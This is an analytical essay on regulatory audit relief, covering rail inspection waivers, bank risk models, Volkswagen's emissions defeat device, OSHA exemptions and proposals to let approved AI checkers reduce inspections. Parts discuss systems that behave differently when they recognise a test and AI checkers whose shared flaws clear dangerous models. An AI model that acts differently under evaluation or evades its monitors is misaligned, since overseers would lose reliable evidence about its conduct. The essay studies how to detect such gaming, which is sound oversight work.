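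An earlier government experiment, reported in FRA's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017), compared inspectors and the machine directly. At each of two sites, in Virginia and Texas, four FRA inspectors rode along the track in a road vehicle fitted with rail wheels and pressed a button whenever they saw a problem. A machine measured the same track, and four experts removed its likely false alarms. An independent consultant then verified the findings and looked for problems that both the inspectors and the machine had missed.

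Overall, the two methods were about equally sensitive. The machine was better at finding safety-critical geometry problems, while inspectors were better at finding the full range of track that needed maintenance. Inspectors failed to report 57% of problems on average, and the machine missed 66%. At least one inspector noticed that water had washed away the stones beneath the track near a broken drain pipe, but the machine did not detect this.

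The study was small, and both methods might do better in normal use, since the inspectors were encouraged to stay in the vehicle and the machine's own vehicle was too light to press the track down as a train does. But the miss rates help explain the value of a second weekly visit. If each visit independently misses 57% of problems, two visits leave 32% undiscovered after a week, compared with 57% for one visit. If inspectors keep missing the same hidden problems, the second visit helps less.

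### The claim of 4.54 against 0.01

One comparison makes the machine look hundreds of times better than inspectors. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story, reports that manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles over two years of testing, compared with 4.54 where BNSF combined the machine with fewer visual inspections.

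The story doesn't cite a document for the numbers. They come just after a quote from BNSF's argument to FRA that the machine was better at detecting geometry defects, so they probably come from BNSF and cover only those defects.

CSX's figures for April 2026, before it began using the waiver, show how much that would matter. In *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), BMWED, the union that represents track inspectors, reports that inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles, none of them geometry defects. The machine found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles.

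| Defects counted | Found by inspectors, per 100 miles | Found by machine, per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 0 | 0.22 |
| All kinds | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The machine found far more geometry defects than inspectors, but inspectors found twice as many defects per mile overall. They also could not confirm a third of the machine's findings on the ground.

BNSF's figure of 4.54 is more than twice the waiver's limit of 2.0. Either BNSF counted defects differently, or that track would have failed the test a railroad must now pass to keep its relief.

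### What the trigger leaves out

The main objection to FRA's trigger is that it counts only defects found by the machine, while the inspections the machine replaces also find other kinds. If ties began to rot faster, both geometry rates could stay within their limits for months. Inspectors would still come once a week, but the second weekly visit would not automatically return, however many rotten ties they reported.

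In the first month of reduced inspections on BNSF's southern lines, inspectors found 2,560 defects and the machine found 157, according to BMWED. The defects found by inspectors, about 94% of those reported, had no effect on the trigger.

The union also says that 74% of track defects are ones only a human can detect. This is probably a share of defect types, not individual defects, because FRA's trigger uses six geometry measures and the senators counted 17 other kinds of defect, and 17 out of 23 is 74%. Such a figure counts common and very rare defects equally, so it can't show how many dangerous defects the machine would miss.

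The railroads reply that the machine detects the symptoms of other problems. Mike Rush of AAR argues that if the ties and stones fail, the track's geometry will change. This is often true, but the change may come too late. The washed-out stones in the 2017 study had not yet produced a geometry defect that the machine could find, and a fallen tree would never produce one. The argument is strongest for problems that develop slowly and affect geometry well before they become dangerous.

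The railroads also say inspectors can use the time they save to examine switches and other equipment more closely. Norfolk Southern reported improvements during its 18-month test in defects the machine can't detect. Closer examinations would be a benefit, but the waiver doesn't require railroads to use the time this way.

Union Pacific makes a better point about the defect counts in *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026), which says that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects the company's inspectors found on waiver lines. The trigger should not count a loose fastener and a badly bent rail equally, but it should include the other 4% of defects if they needed faster action. If the same share applied to the more than 2,100 conditions that the inspectors had reported since March, about 84 would be urgent.

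FRA responds that it kept the weekly inspection and can pause the relief after derailments caused by the track, or if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's. This power is useful, but officials decide whether to use it, and FRA has set no numerical threshold that would require them to act.

FRA's 2021 waiver for BNSF went further by including a measure of the defects found by visual inspection. Under the 2025 waiver, railroads still report those defects, but no number of them automatically restores an inspection. This looks like a mistake, because the monthly reports already contain the data for a broader trigger.

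An Amtrak train derailed in Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then warned against replacing inspectors with the machine, according to TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025).

A trigger for AI could have the same gap. If Utah restored full physician review only when the AI model that checks Doctronic's renewals flagged too many of them, mistakes that both models missed would never count toward the trigger.

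### The first results

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF on 5 April, followed by CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August. The union, BMWED, quickly published its reading of the first reports from Union Pacific and BNSF. *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) says inspectors found about 3,573 defects and the machine about 454. The union's web page gives different figures, which add up to about 3,170 and 247 for the lines already under the waiver, but inspectors still found far more defects than the machine.

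Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for severe defects. The union's letter does not say whether twice-weekly inspections returned on those routes. The monthly reports should show whether they did, because they have to give the reason for each visual inspection, including whether a breach of the limits prompted it. FRA could make reversions easier to track by publishing a list of every one, with its start and end dates.

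BNSF also reported more than 1,000 untested miles, and Union Pacific more than 100. The union says FRA had to monitor the gaps so that railroads did not reduce visual inspections where they had missed the required machine tests. The automatic trigger applies to high defect rates but has no provision for missing test results. A regulator should treat a missed test as a failed one. Otherwise, an operator with no results could keep its relief.

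In September, Union Pacific said the machine had found more than 200 geometry defects since March, five times as many as visual inspections alone. The company also reported no derailments caused by the track. The union had counted three derailments on these lines in just over a month, but both statements may be true because derailments can have other causes.

Five months without such a derailment is encouraging but weak evidence. A group of lines that normally has two a year would have none in five months about 43% of the time, and about 19% of the time even if the risk had doubled. A derailment should lead to an investigation, but derailments are too rare to be the main trigger for bringing inspections back.

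Some lines have also kept more inspections than the waiver requires. Union Pacific says it still inspects beyond the weekly minimum. Norfolk Southern trains derailed twice near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after the company's waiver took effect, but Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company said it had not reduced visual inspections there. If so, reduced inspections did not cause those derailments. For the same reason, a good record on such lines would not show that cutting inspections is safe, and FRA says it won't accept the data for that purpose.

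### Choosing the limits and the groups

FRA uses the same limits for every railroad, although some start with much better track than others. CSX's April rate of 0.22 defects per 100 miles could rise ninefold before it passed the limit of 2.0. A regulator could instead restore inspections when a railroad's rate reaches the general limit or twice its own earlier rate, whichever is lower. For CSX, that would be about 0.45. The earlier rate should come from before the railroad applied, so that the railroad has no reason to inflate it.

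Railroads also propose their own groups of track and can change them only once a year. Union Pacific divided about 2,198 miles into ten groups, while CSX put all 4,516 miles into one. The table shows how these groupings affect the limit for severe defects if each railroad tests every mile once a month and defects occur independently at random.

| Group | Severe defects allowed | Chance of reversion if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of reversion if the true rate is twice the limit |
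|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific's average, 220 miles | 0 | 10% | 36% |
| CSX, 4,516 miles | 4 | 8% | 95% |

It is much easier to tell good track from bad with the large group, because chance often determines whether the small one reverts. Union Pacific's three breaches could have involved only a few defects.

But in a large group, one line can be in bad condition without pushing the group over its limit. CSX's group contains 40 subdivisions, which average about 113 miles each. One of them could have 80 geometry defects, or about 71 per 100 miles, and the group would stay under 2.0 per 100 miles if the others stayed at 0.22. The limit on severe defects would catch this only if more than four of the 80 were severe. The regulator could use large groups for the overall rates and add a separate limit for each line, such as ten ordinary defects or three severe ones in a month.

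If the defect rate is divided by miles tested, a railroad can also lower it by retesting good track. Suppose a railroad has 1,000 miles of poor track with 40 defects and 1,000 miles of good track with 5. If it tests everything once, it finds 45 defects in 2,000 miles, or 2.25 per 100, and inspections return. If it tests the good track four times and finds five defects each time, it has 60 defects in 5,000 miles, or 1.2 per 100, and keeps its relief. The regulator can prevent this by counting only the latest test of each mile.

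### Requiring the machine without reducing inspections

In October 2024, under the previous administration, FRA had proposed almost the opposite policy. FRA's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) would have required machine tests at least three times a year on most important lines while keeping every visual inspection. Railroads would have had to act on a defect within an hour of the machine passing over it, and to sign and explain any change to the machine's data. FRA expected railroads to need 94 more workers, at a total cost of about $123 million over ten years.

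FRA also said that the railroads affected by the proposal were already testing at least that often, so it didn't need to offer relief to get them to adopt the machine. At most, the waiver brings more frequent tests and better reporting, and FRA could have tried to require both. The twelve senators asked FRA to finish the 2024 rule instead of granting the waiver. The Secure Tracks Act, a bill the union supports, would write twice-weekly inspections into law.

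The waiver's one remaining advantage is that it could show whether the second weekly inspection is worth keeping. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the waiver as expanded field testing. But the railroads choose which lines to include and may choose their best. FRA would learn much more if it randomly assigned some of the proposed lines to keep two inspections a week, with the same machine tests on all the proposed lines.

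### Terms for a better trigger

The following terms keep FRA's automatic deadline and fill the main gaps.

| Part | FRA's waiver | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Geometry defects found by the machine | Add urgent defects found by inspectors |
| Threshold | The same limits for all railroads | Add a limit based on each railroad's earlier rate |
| Delay | Inspections return the next inspection week | Apply this to missed tests too, and require two good tests before relief resumes |
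| Scope | Groups proposed by the railroad | Add a limit for each line |
| Independent check | FRA may send its own vehicles and inspectors | Require FRA to re-inspect random stretches every quarter, and restore inspections if it finds too many missed defects |

The regulator should count inspectors' findings per 100 miles of track per month, regardless of the number of visits. If ten urgent defects appear on a line each week and inspectors find them all, they find about five per visit when they visit twice a week and ten when they visit once. A count per visit would therefore double after relief began, even though the track was no worse.

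Even that count may fall just because inspectors visit less often, so the random re-inspections matter. FRA's inspectors should walk the chosen stretches soon after the railroad's own inspector has checked them, and look for everything the rules cover.

Finally, the operator must still have enough people to do the restored inspections. If a group of lines needs 20 inspectors for two visits a week and the railroad has only 10 left after staff cuts, it can't resume full inspections by Sunday. The regulator would then have to overlook the breach or restrict the trains. FRA's conditions require training but set no minimum number of inspectors. A regulator could require a reserve of inspectors and test it once a year by ordering a week of full inspections at short notice.

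## Checking whether operators exploit the relief

A reversion trigger depends on figures that operators haven't manipulated. FRA had to forbid railroads from lowering a speed limit just before a track test, and most offers of relief can be exploited in similar ways.

A regulator has two problems to look for. Operators who expect to fail audits may be the most eager to join, which economists call adverse selection. Operators who have joined may then take less care or manipulate the system, which is a form of moral hazard. A stricter entry test keeps out poor performers, but it doesn't stop a good operator from getting worse once the audits end.

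The table shows how each problem would appear in data. It assumes that firms outside the scheme get 3% of their outputs wrong throughout.

| Problem | Error rate before joining | Afterward, measured independently | Afterward, in the operator's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performers join | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Members take less care | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Members manipulate the figures | 3% | 5% | 3% |

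A regulator that measured only the true error rate after relief began would find 5% in every row. It also needs each member's record from before that member joined, to tell the first problem from the others, and a measurement the operator does not control, to tell carelessness from manipulation.

A rise in a firm's errors after it gains an exemption can look like carelessness but be due to chance. Suppose a scheme admits firms whose error rate was below 2% last year. Some of them normally run at 3% and had a lucky year, so their rate will drift back up after they join, even if nobody changes anything. The regulator can allow for this by comparing the firms that joined with firms that had an equally good year but did not join.

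### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, so that they can absorb losses. Under the Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could choose between two ways of calculating how much capital it needed. The standard approach used fixed risk weights. Under the other, the bank used its own statistical models, which did not have to involve AI, to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and it needed less capital when the estimate was lower.

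The relief here was a lower capital requirement, not fewer checks, because supervisors had to approve every model. But the case shows what can happen when an operator's own measurements determine its burden. The relief was also partly a reward, since regulators set the formula so that banks using models would need slightly less capital on average, to compensate them for the cost of building the models.

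*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied German corporate loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the models, but these were the largest and made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, a process that took up to five years. In the meantime, a bank reported default estimates for all its portfolios, but the estimates affected its capital requirements only in the approved ones. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year, when only one of the estimates affected capital requirements.

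Banks reported a 22% to 29% lower chance of default for the same company when the estimate affected their capital. The averages for all the loans show the same pattern.

| | Estimates affected capital | Estimates did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

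The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer. That suggests they knew about the risk, although the researchers could work out rates for only a small share of the loans.

The estimates were furthest off where a low figure saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans that the models rated safest, the average predicted default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. In the riskiest quarter, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower estimates than better-funded banks for the same company. By the researchers' rough calculation, if the formula had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

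Selection could explain some of this if banks moved the portfolios with the most optimistic models first, but the underestimates came mainly from loans made after the reform. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched, and supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut.

There is also a more innocent explanation. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company is the most likely to offer it a cheap loan and win its business, so a bank can end up with loans whose risk its model underestimates without anyone intending it. The interest rates are evidence that this is not the full explanation, but Behn and colleagues do not rule it out, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. There is strong evidence that the incentive biased the estimates, but weaker evidence about what anyone intended.

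The approved models were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. But a model can rank every borrower correctly while estimating each one's risk at half its true level, and it would still pass an entry test that checks only the ranking. A regulator should also test whether the predicted number of errors or defaults matches the actual number.

Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, with the largest increase going to companies that the models rated as safe. This was the intended effect of the reform, but the banks also understated risk most on these loans. The extra credit may have been valuable, and the study does not weigh its value against the risk. It does show that exploitation of the relief can spread, because operators who exploit it can take business from those who don't.

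### A limit on what models can save

Supervisors first tried to repair the models. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that a European Central Bank review of the models from 2016 to 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings. The review raised banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models reviewed. Large unexplained differences between banks remained.

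Regulators had meanwhile agreed in 2017 on a cruder remedy, the output floor. A bank that uses its own models can't count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. If the standard calculation gives 140 and the models give 76, the bank must use 101.5. At a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08, which is still less than the 11.2 it would need without models.

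The floor limits the gain from a biased model without requiring anyone to prove the bias. But it also forces a bank whose loans really are very safe to hold extra capital, and a bank whose unbiased figure would be 130 can still report 105 without triggering the floor. The equivalent for audit relief would be a minimum audit rate that applies however good an operator's results look.

The floor is still being phased in, and its future is in dispute. In the EU it is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Some temporary exceptions last until 2032, and the EU could extend them to 2036. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). In March 2026, American regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using most of their own credit risk models, which would make a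 floor largely unnecessary in the US. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expects a final vote by the end of December (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*).

France's bank regulator wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting relief (Wilkes (2026), *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). A senior French official argues that the model repairs have already dealt with the unexplained differences (Alexander (2026), *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The repairs were substantial, so the argument deserves consideration. But supervisors have to review the models again as banks change them, and the floor gives some protection even when a review misses something.

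### Volkswagen and the clean scan

Many American states used to measure a car's exhaust at the tailpipe. In the early 2000s they began plugging a scanner into newer cars to read the diagnostic computer instead. That computer runs ordinary software, not AI. The scan is quick and cheap, and it can reveal a failing part before the exhaust gets much dirtier. However, the manufacturer writes the software that decides whether the car has a fault.

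From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. During a test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The diagnostic computer detected no fault, because the controls were working as Volkswagen had programmed them.

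Keeping the old tailpipe test would probably not have caught the fraud. Many states did not measure nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, and the software might have recognized a test on rollers anyway. The relief therefore did not cause the fraud. The fraud escaped detection because the official checks either took place under conditions Volkswagen could predict or relied on a computer it had programmed.

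The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the problem almost by accident. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to show Europe that clean diesels were possible. In 2013 it paid West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

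The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulators kept testing. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, about seven years after the first cars went on sale. By then it had sold roughly 480,000 cars in the United States with the engine the regulators were testing.

Some garages have also cheated on the scan by plugging the scanner into a different car that they knew would pass, a fraud known as clean scanning. States can detect it by checking whether the identification number and other data from the scanned car's computer match the car on the form.

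### Exempt workplaces where people died

The US Voluntary Protection Programs, which involve no automation, exempt workplaces with good safety systems from OSHA's routine inspections. OSHA still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. To qualify, a site must have a below-average injury rate and pass a review that usually takes three to five staff about four days. OSHA repeats the review every three to five years for most members.

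The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA often did not enforce these conditions. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) identified 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. The table shows what OSHA did about the sites.

| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until the next scheduled review | 17 |
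| Placed on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| Left voluntarily | 5 |
| Investigation unfinished | 3 |

One of the 17 had three fatal incidents. Another site kept the highest membership grade after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious. One of the ten concerned discrepancies in the site's injury records.

The injury rate a site reported differed from the rate OSHA noted on its visit at 35% of the sites where GAO could compare the two. One site reported a rate of zero when the real figure was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers. In almost 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, the regional office had not obtained the approval it needed to see workers' medical records, so it could not verify the rate properly. Even by their own figures, 12% of sites had a three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One had a rate of 10.0, compared with an industry average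 of 2.4.

OSHA defended the programs on the grounds that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages. It considered this the best measure of success and saw no need for further evaluation. Some employees also praised the programs. At one site, membership had led managers to fix several hazards that workers had complained about for years.

The 32 deaths do not prove that the programs failed. GAO's counts of sites and their average size imply that members employed about 520,000 people in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, so the deaths come to roughly one a year for every 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally. This comparison favors the programs, although it is crude because the national figure includes fishing, farming and other very dangerous work, and OSHA's list of deaths may have been incomplete.

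The stronger criticism is that OSHA could not tell whether the exemption did any good. It had never compared members with similar sites outside the programs. A survey it commissioned got complete answers from only 34% of members, and nobody checked the answers. Meanwhile OSHA set its regional offices targets for recruiting new sites, and membership doubled in five years. Such targets give staff a reason not to expel operators.

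In August 2009 OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to improve how they ran the Voluntary Protection Programs (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

### Five checks and what they would have caught

No single check would have worked in all three cases. The table gives a judgment of what each could have found.

| Check | Bank models | Volkswagen | Voluntary Protection Programs |
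|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced random audits | Little, since one loan file can't show that estimates are too low on average | Nothing, if inspectors used the scanner or a standard laboratory test | Hazards that managers hid before a scheduled review |
| Independent measurement | More defaults than the models predicted | High emissions on the road | Injuries missing from the sites' reports |
| Planted cases | Models that rate identical borrowers as unusually safe | Nothing, if the software recognized the test | Little, since the sites do not process cases |
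| Protected reporting by staff | Any pressure to lower the estimates | The cheating software, perhaps years earlier | Pressure on workers not to report injuries |
| Comparison with similar non-members | Lower estimates for the same company | Other diesels that met the limit on the same roads | Whether membership reduced injuries |

**Unannounced random audits** that rarely catch carelessness need a large penalty to deter it. Suppose an operator saves $10,000 a year by taking less care, and audits have a 2% chance of catching it in any year. If the only penalty is losing relief worth $16,000 a year for five years, or $80,000 in total, the expected loss is $1,600 a year, so the operator still gains by being careless. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 12.5% or the penalty above $500,000. It can also compare unannounced visits with scheduled ones. If auditors find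 errors in 2% of outputs at scheduled visits and 5% at unannounced ones, the operator is preparing for the scheduled visits.

Independent measurement is useful only if someone looks at all the results together. German supervisors could have compared predictions with defaults, but they assessed the models one at a time. Suppose each of 20 models predicts four defaults in its portfolio and six occur. For any one model, six or more would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Across all 20, the models predict 80 defaults and 120 occur. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance unless something such as a recession hit every portfolio. The loans whose estimates did not yet count help rule out such a shock, because the same banks predicted those defaults fairly well.

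The measurement also has to be hard for the operator to influence. Workers' compensation claims are better than a site's own injury log, but a manager who discourages workers from reporting injuries may also discourage them from filing claims. Hospital records would be a useful second source.

Planted cases can test the whole operation, including the operator's staff as well as the reviewers. If a system caught 95% of known errors in its entry test but later catches only 45 of 60 equally difficult planted errors (75%), it has almost certainly got worse or someone has changed it.

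Operators, like reviewers, may take more care with cases they recognize as a test. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same loans and other exposures. According to Arnal and Lannoo, differences in the banks' estimates were enough to move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. But the banks knew they were taking part, so a bank that wanted to hide an optimistic model could have given more cautious estimates than usual.

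A regulator can check for this by comparing how often a system catches planted errors with how often it catches errors in ordinary outputs. If it catches 95% of the planted ones but independent reviewers find it catches only 70% of equally difficult real ones, it is probably treating the planted cases differently. Volkswagen's cars showed the same kind of gap between their emissions in the laboratory and on the road. For a system that renews prescriptions, the regulator could recruit volunteers to send in realistic requests that the system should refuse, and arrange for pharmacies to cancel any it approves.

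**Protected reporting** can reveal problems that measurements weren't designed to find. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that some engineers had objected to the software during development and that managers had told them to continue. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulators that the cars behaved differently on a test. With a confidential line to the regulator and a ban on retaliation, someone might have told them years earlier. The regulator should also ask employees directly. GAO heard about managers pressing workers not to report injuries because it interviewed employees, and auditors can interview a few randomly chosen staff at each visit.

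**Comparison with similar non-members** has to start before the relief does. Suppose an industry averages 4.0 injuries per 100 workers, and members and a matched group of non-members both had a rate of 2.0 in the year before the scheme. Two years later, the members' rate is 2.1 and the non-members' rate is 1.7. The members' rate is still about half the industry average, but it is 0.4 higher than it would probably have been without relief.

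Matching can't remove every difference between volunteers and other firms, because firms may volunteer for reasons that don't appear in the data. If more operators apply than the regulator can admit at once, it can choose the first group by lottery and use the rest for comparison while they wait. As in the German rollout, it should also require applicants to report their figures for a year before those figures count toward relief. A sudden improvement once the figures start to count would then be easy to see.

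## Deciding whether an advanced AI system qualifies

Most systems that have earned audit relief do one narrow job, such as scoring a slide or measuring a rail. An advanced AI model can do many jobs, including checking whether a company obeys the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 working paper by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, suggests that regulators might be more lenient with firms that use approved AI to check their compliance.

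### The automated-compliance proposal

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over much of the computer-based work of compliance, such as testing other AI systems, monitoring for security incidents and filing reports. If a regulator can identify systems that do this work well, it could inspect firms that use them properly less often or less invasively, or grant those firms a rebuttable presumption of compliance for the time they use the system. Alternatively, a statute could treat proper use of the system as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

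Conclusive evidence is the hardest of these to justify because it would prevent an injured person from showing that the approved system had failed. Lawsuits are one of the ways to discover errors once inspections stop.

The proposal comes with conditions:

- The firm must use the system properly. It loses protection if it gives the AI incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulates it into a false finding of compliance.
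- The AI should be able to withstand such manipulation.
- The regulator must be confident that the system achieves the intended safety results in real use.
- Several vendors should ideally compete, so that prices stay low and small firms can afford the system.

These conditions are sensible, but the one about honest use is hard to enforce. The exemption reduces inspections, so the regulator has fewer chances to discover that a firm left something out. The remaining inspections should therefore focus on what the firm feeds into the system.

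O'Keefe and Frazier don't say how accurate a system must be to earn lighter inspection. They give illustrative numbers for a related idea, a law that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against the unauthorized export of AI models that would help an amateur make a pathogen. The law would take effect once an automated system could identify the covered models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, at a price of at most $10,000 per model. The system would also have to produce a summary that a person can review.

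### The case for relief at its strongest

Some AI systems already outperform the specialists whose checks they might replace, as the Danish chest X-ray study found. General-purpose models are also improving quickly. In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of advanced AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests (METR, 2026).

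Human review also delays decisions and can add errors. In the Manchester cervical screening trial, readers dismissed abnormal cells that the machine had correctly flagged. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the 100 errors but also overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The review removes 50 errors and adds 198, so 248 decisions end up wrong instead of 100. Review would reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned fewer than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. If the system's error rate fell to 0.1%, that limit would fall to about 0.05%, which few people could meet.

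The volume of output can make full human review impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' actions for signs that a model had reached the open internet. Reading them at one a minute would have taken about 4,000 working years.

All of this is a strong argument against having a person approve every output before release, but a much weaker one against random audits afterward. An auditor who reads 500 finished decisions delays none of them, can get a second opinion before overturning one, and has the same amount of work whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten million.

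### Evidence that expires with the model

METR published its summary on Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and one on its successor, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later, on 1 September (METR, 2026). The Swedish mammography trial had to wait about two years to count interval cancers. A developer that replaced its model every twelve weeks would release eight more models over that period, so by the time the regulator had excellent evidence about the original model, nobody would be using it.

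Faster tests provide less evidence. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was making a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research, so it did not need to measure accuracy at any particular job. A regulator deciding on an exemption would need to measure that accuracy, and might have no more time than METR did.

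Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities because it didn't have enough hard tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

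A regulator that demands a full new test for every version could delay updates, and Upstart gave up its no-action letter when reviews held up a change to its model. A method that takes less work is to run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have people review only those where the answers differ. Suppose the versions give different answers in 300 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers find that the new version is right in 180 of these, the old one in 90, and neither in 30. The new version therefore makes 90 fewer errors across all 10,000 cases, though reviewers checked only 300.

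This method works only for outputs that reviewers can compare, such as approvals and refusals. The stored cases must also resemble current ones, and the developer must not have trained the new version on the stored cases. Even then, the stored cases may not reveal a new kind of failure. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own risk assessment, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The regulator should therefore also restore full review for a first batch of real outputs after each replacement.

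### Errors that repeat across users

An AI model that misapplies a rule may cause the same mistake on the same day in every organization that uses it, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the rule affects only their own files. Ordinary software also repeats its errors, but a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. This is harder with an AI model because nobody wrote its rules line by line.

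The damage would be smaller if organizations used different models that failed on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a regulator using an accuracy test would tend to approve models that fail together.

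In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found the same pattern on a benchmark of legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

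O'Keefe and Frazier want several vendors to encourage competition. But having several vendors would not protect the public from a shared error if their products all rely on the same underlying model, or on models with the same weaknesses. The regulator should at least require each vendor to disclose which model it uses.

When many operators use the same model, its errors are easier to find if someone combines the evidence. Suppose 100 agencies use one model, and a single fault makes 1% of its outputs wrong. If each agency reviews three outputs, it has about a 3% chance of seeing the fault, and an agency that saw it would probably take it for an isolated mistake. Together, the 300 reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and would include three on average. A regulator should therefore pool the samples from every operator that uses the same version.

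### One approved checker and 1,000 systems

Suppose a regulator approves an AI checker that misses 1% of dangerous AI systems and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The regulator stops routinely inspecting the systems the checker clears. Over a year, the checker reviews 1,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous.

If misses are independent, the checker clears 0.5 dangerous systems on average. It has a 61% chance of missing none and about a 1% chance of missing three or more.

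But if all 50 dangerous systems are versions of the same base model, and the checker has a flaw that hides the danger in anything built on that model, the checker will clear all 50. The advertised 1% miss rate could still be accurate if only 1% of the dangerous systems in the entry test came from that base model.

| | Independent misses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems cleared | 0.5 on average | 50 |
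| Dangerous systems flagged | 49.5 on average | 0 |
| Safe systems flagged by mistake | 9.5 on average | 9.5 on average |
| Chance that 50 random inspections of cleared systems find a dangerous one | About 3% | About 93% |

The last row assumes that human inspectors recognize a dangerous system when they examine one. Under that assumption, the inspections have almost nothing to find when misses are independent, but they become very valuable when there is a shared flaw. A regulator that ended them after a few years without findings would save 50 inspections a year but lose its best protection against clearing all 50 dangerous systems.

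The drop in flags from about 59 to about 10 is also a warning sign, but a regulator that doesn't know how many to expect may mistake it for an improvement.

A miss rate below 1% is also hard to prove. The entry test would have to catch about 300 reasonably independent dangerous systems without a miss. If the 300 were made up of 30 versions each of 10 base models, and misses on versions of the same base model had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as about 19 independent systems. Even if the test caught them all, its miss rate could still be about 15%. There may not be 300 models that could help an amateur make a pathogen, and building more for a test would itself be dangerous.

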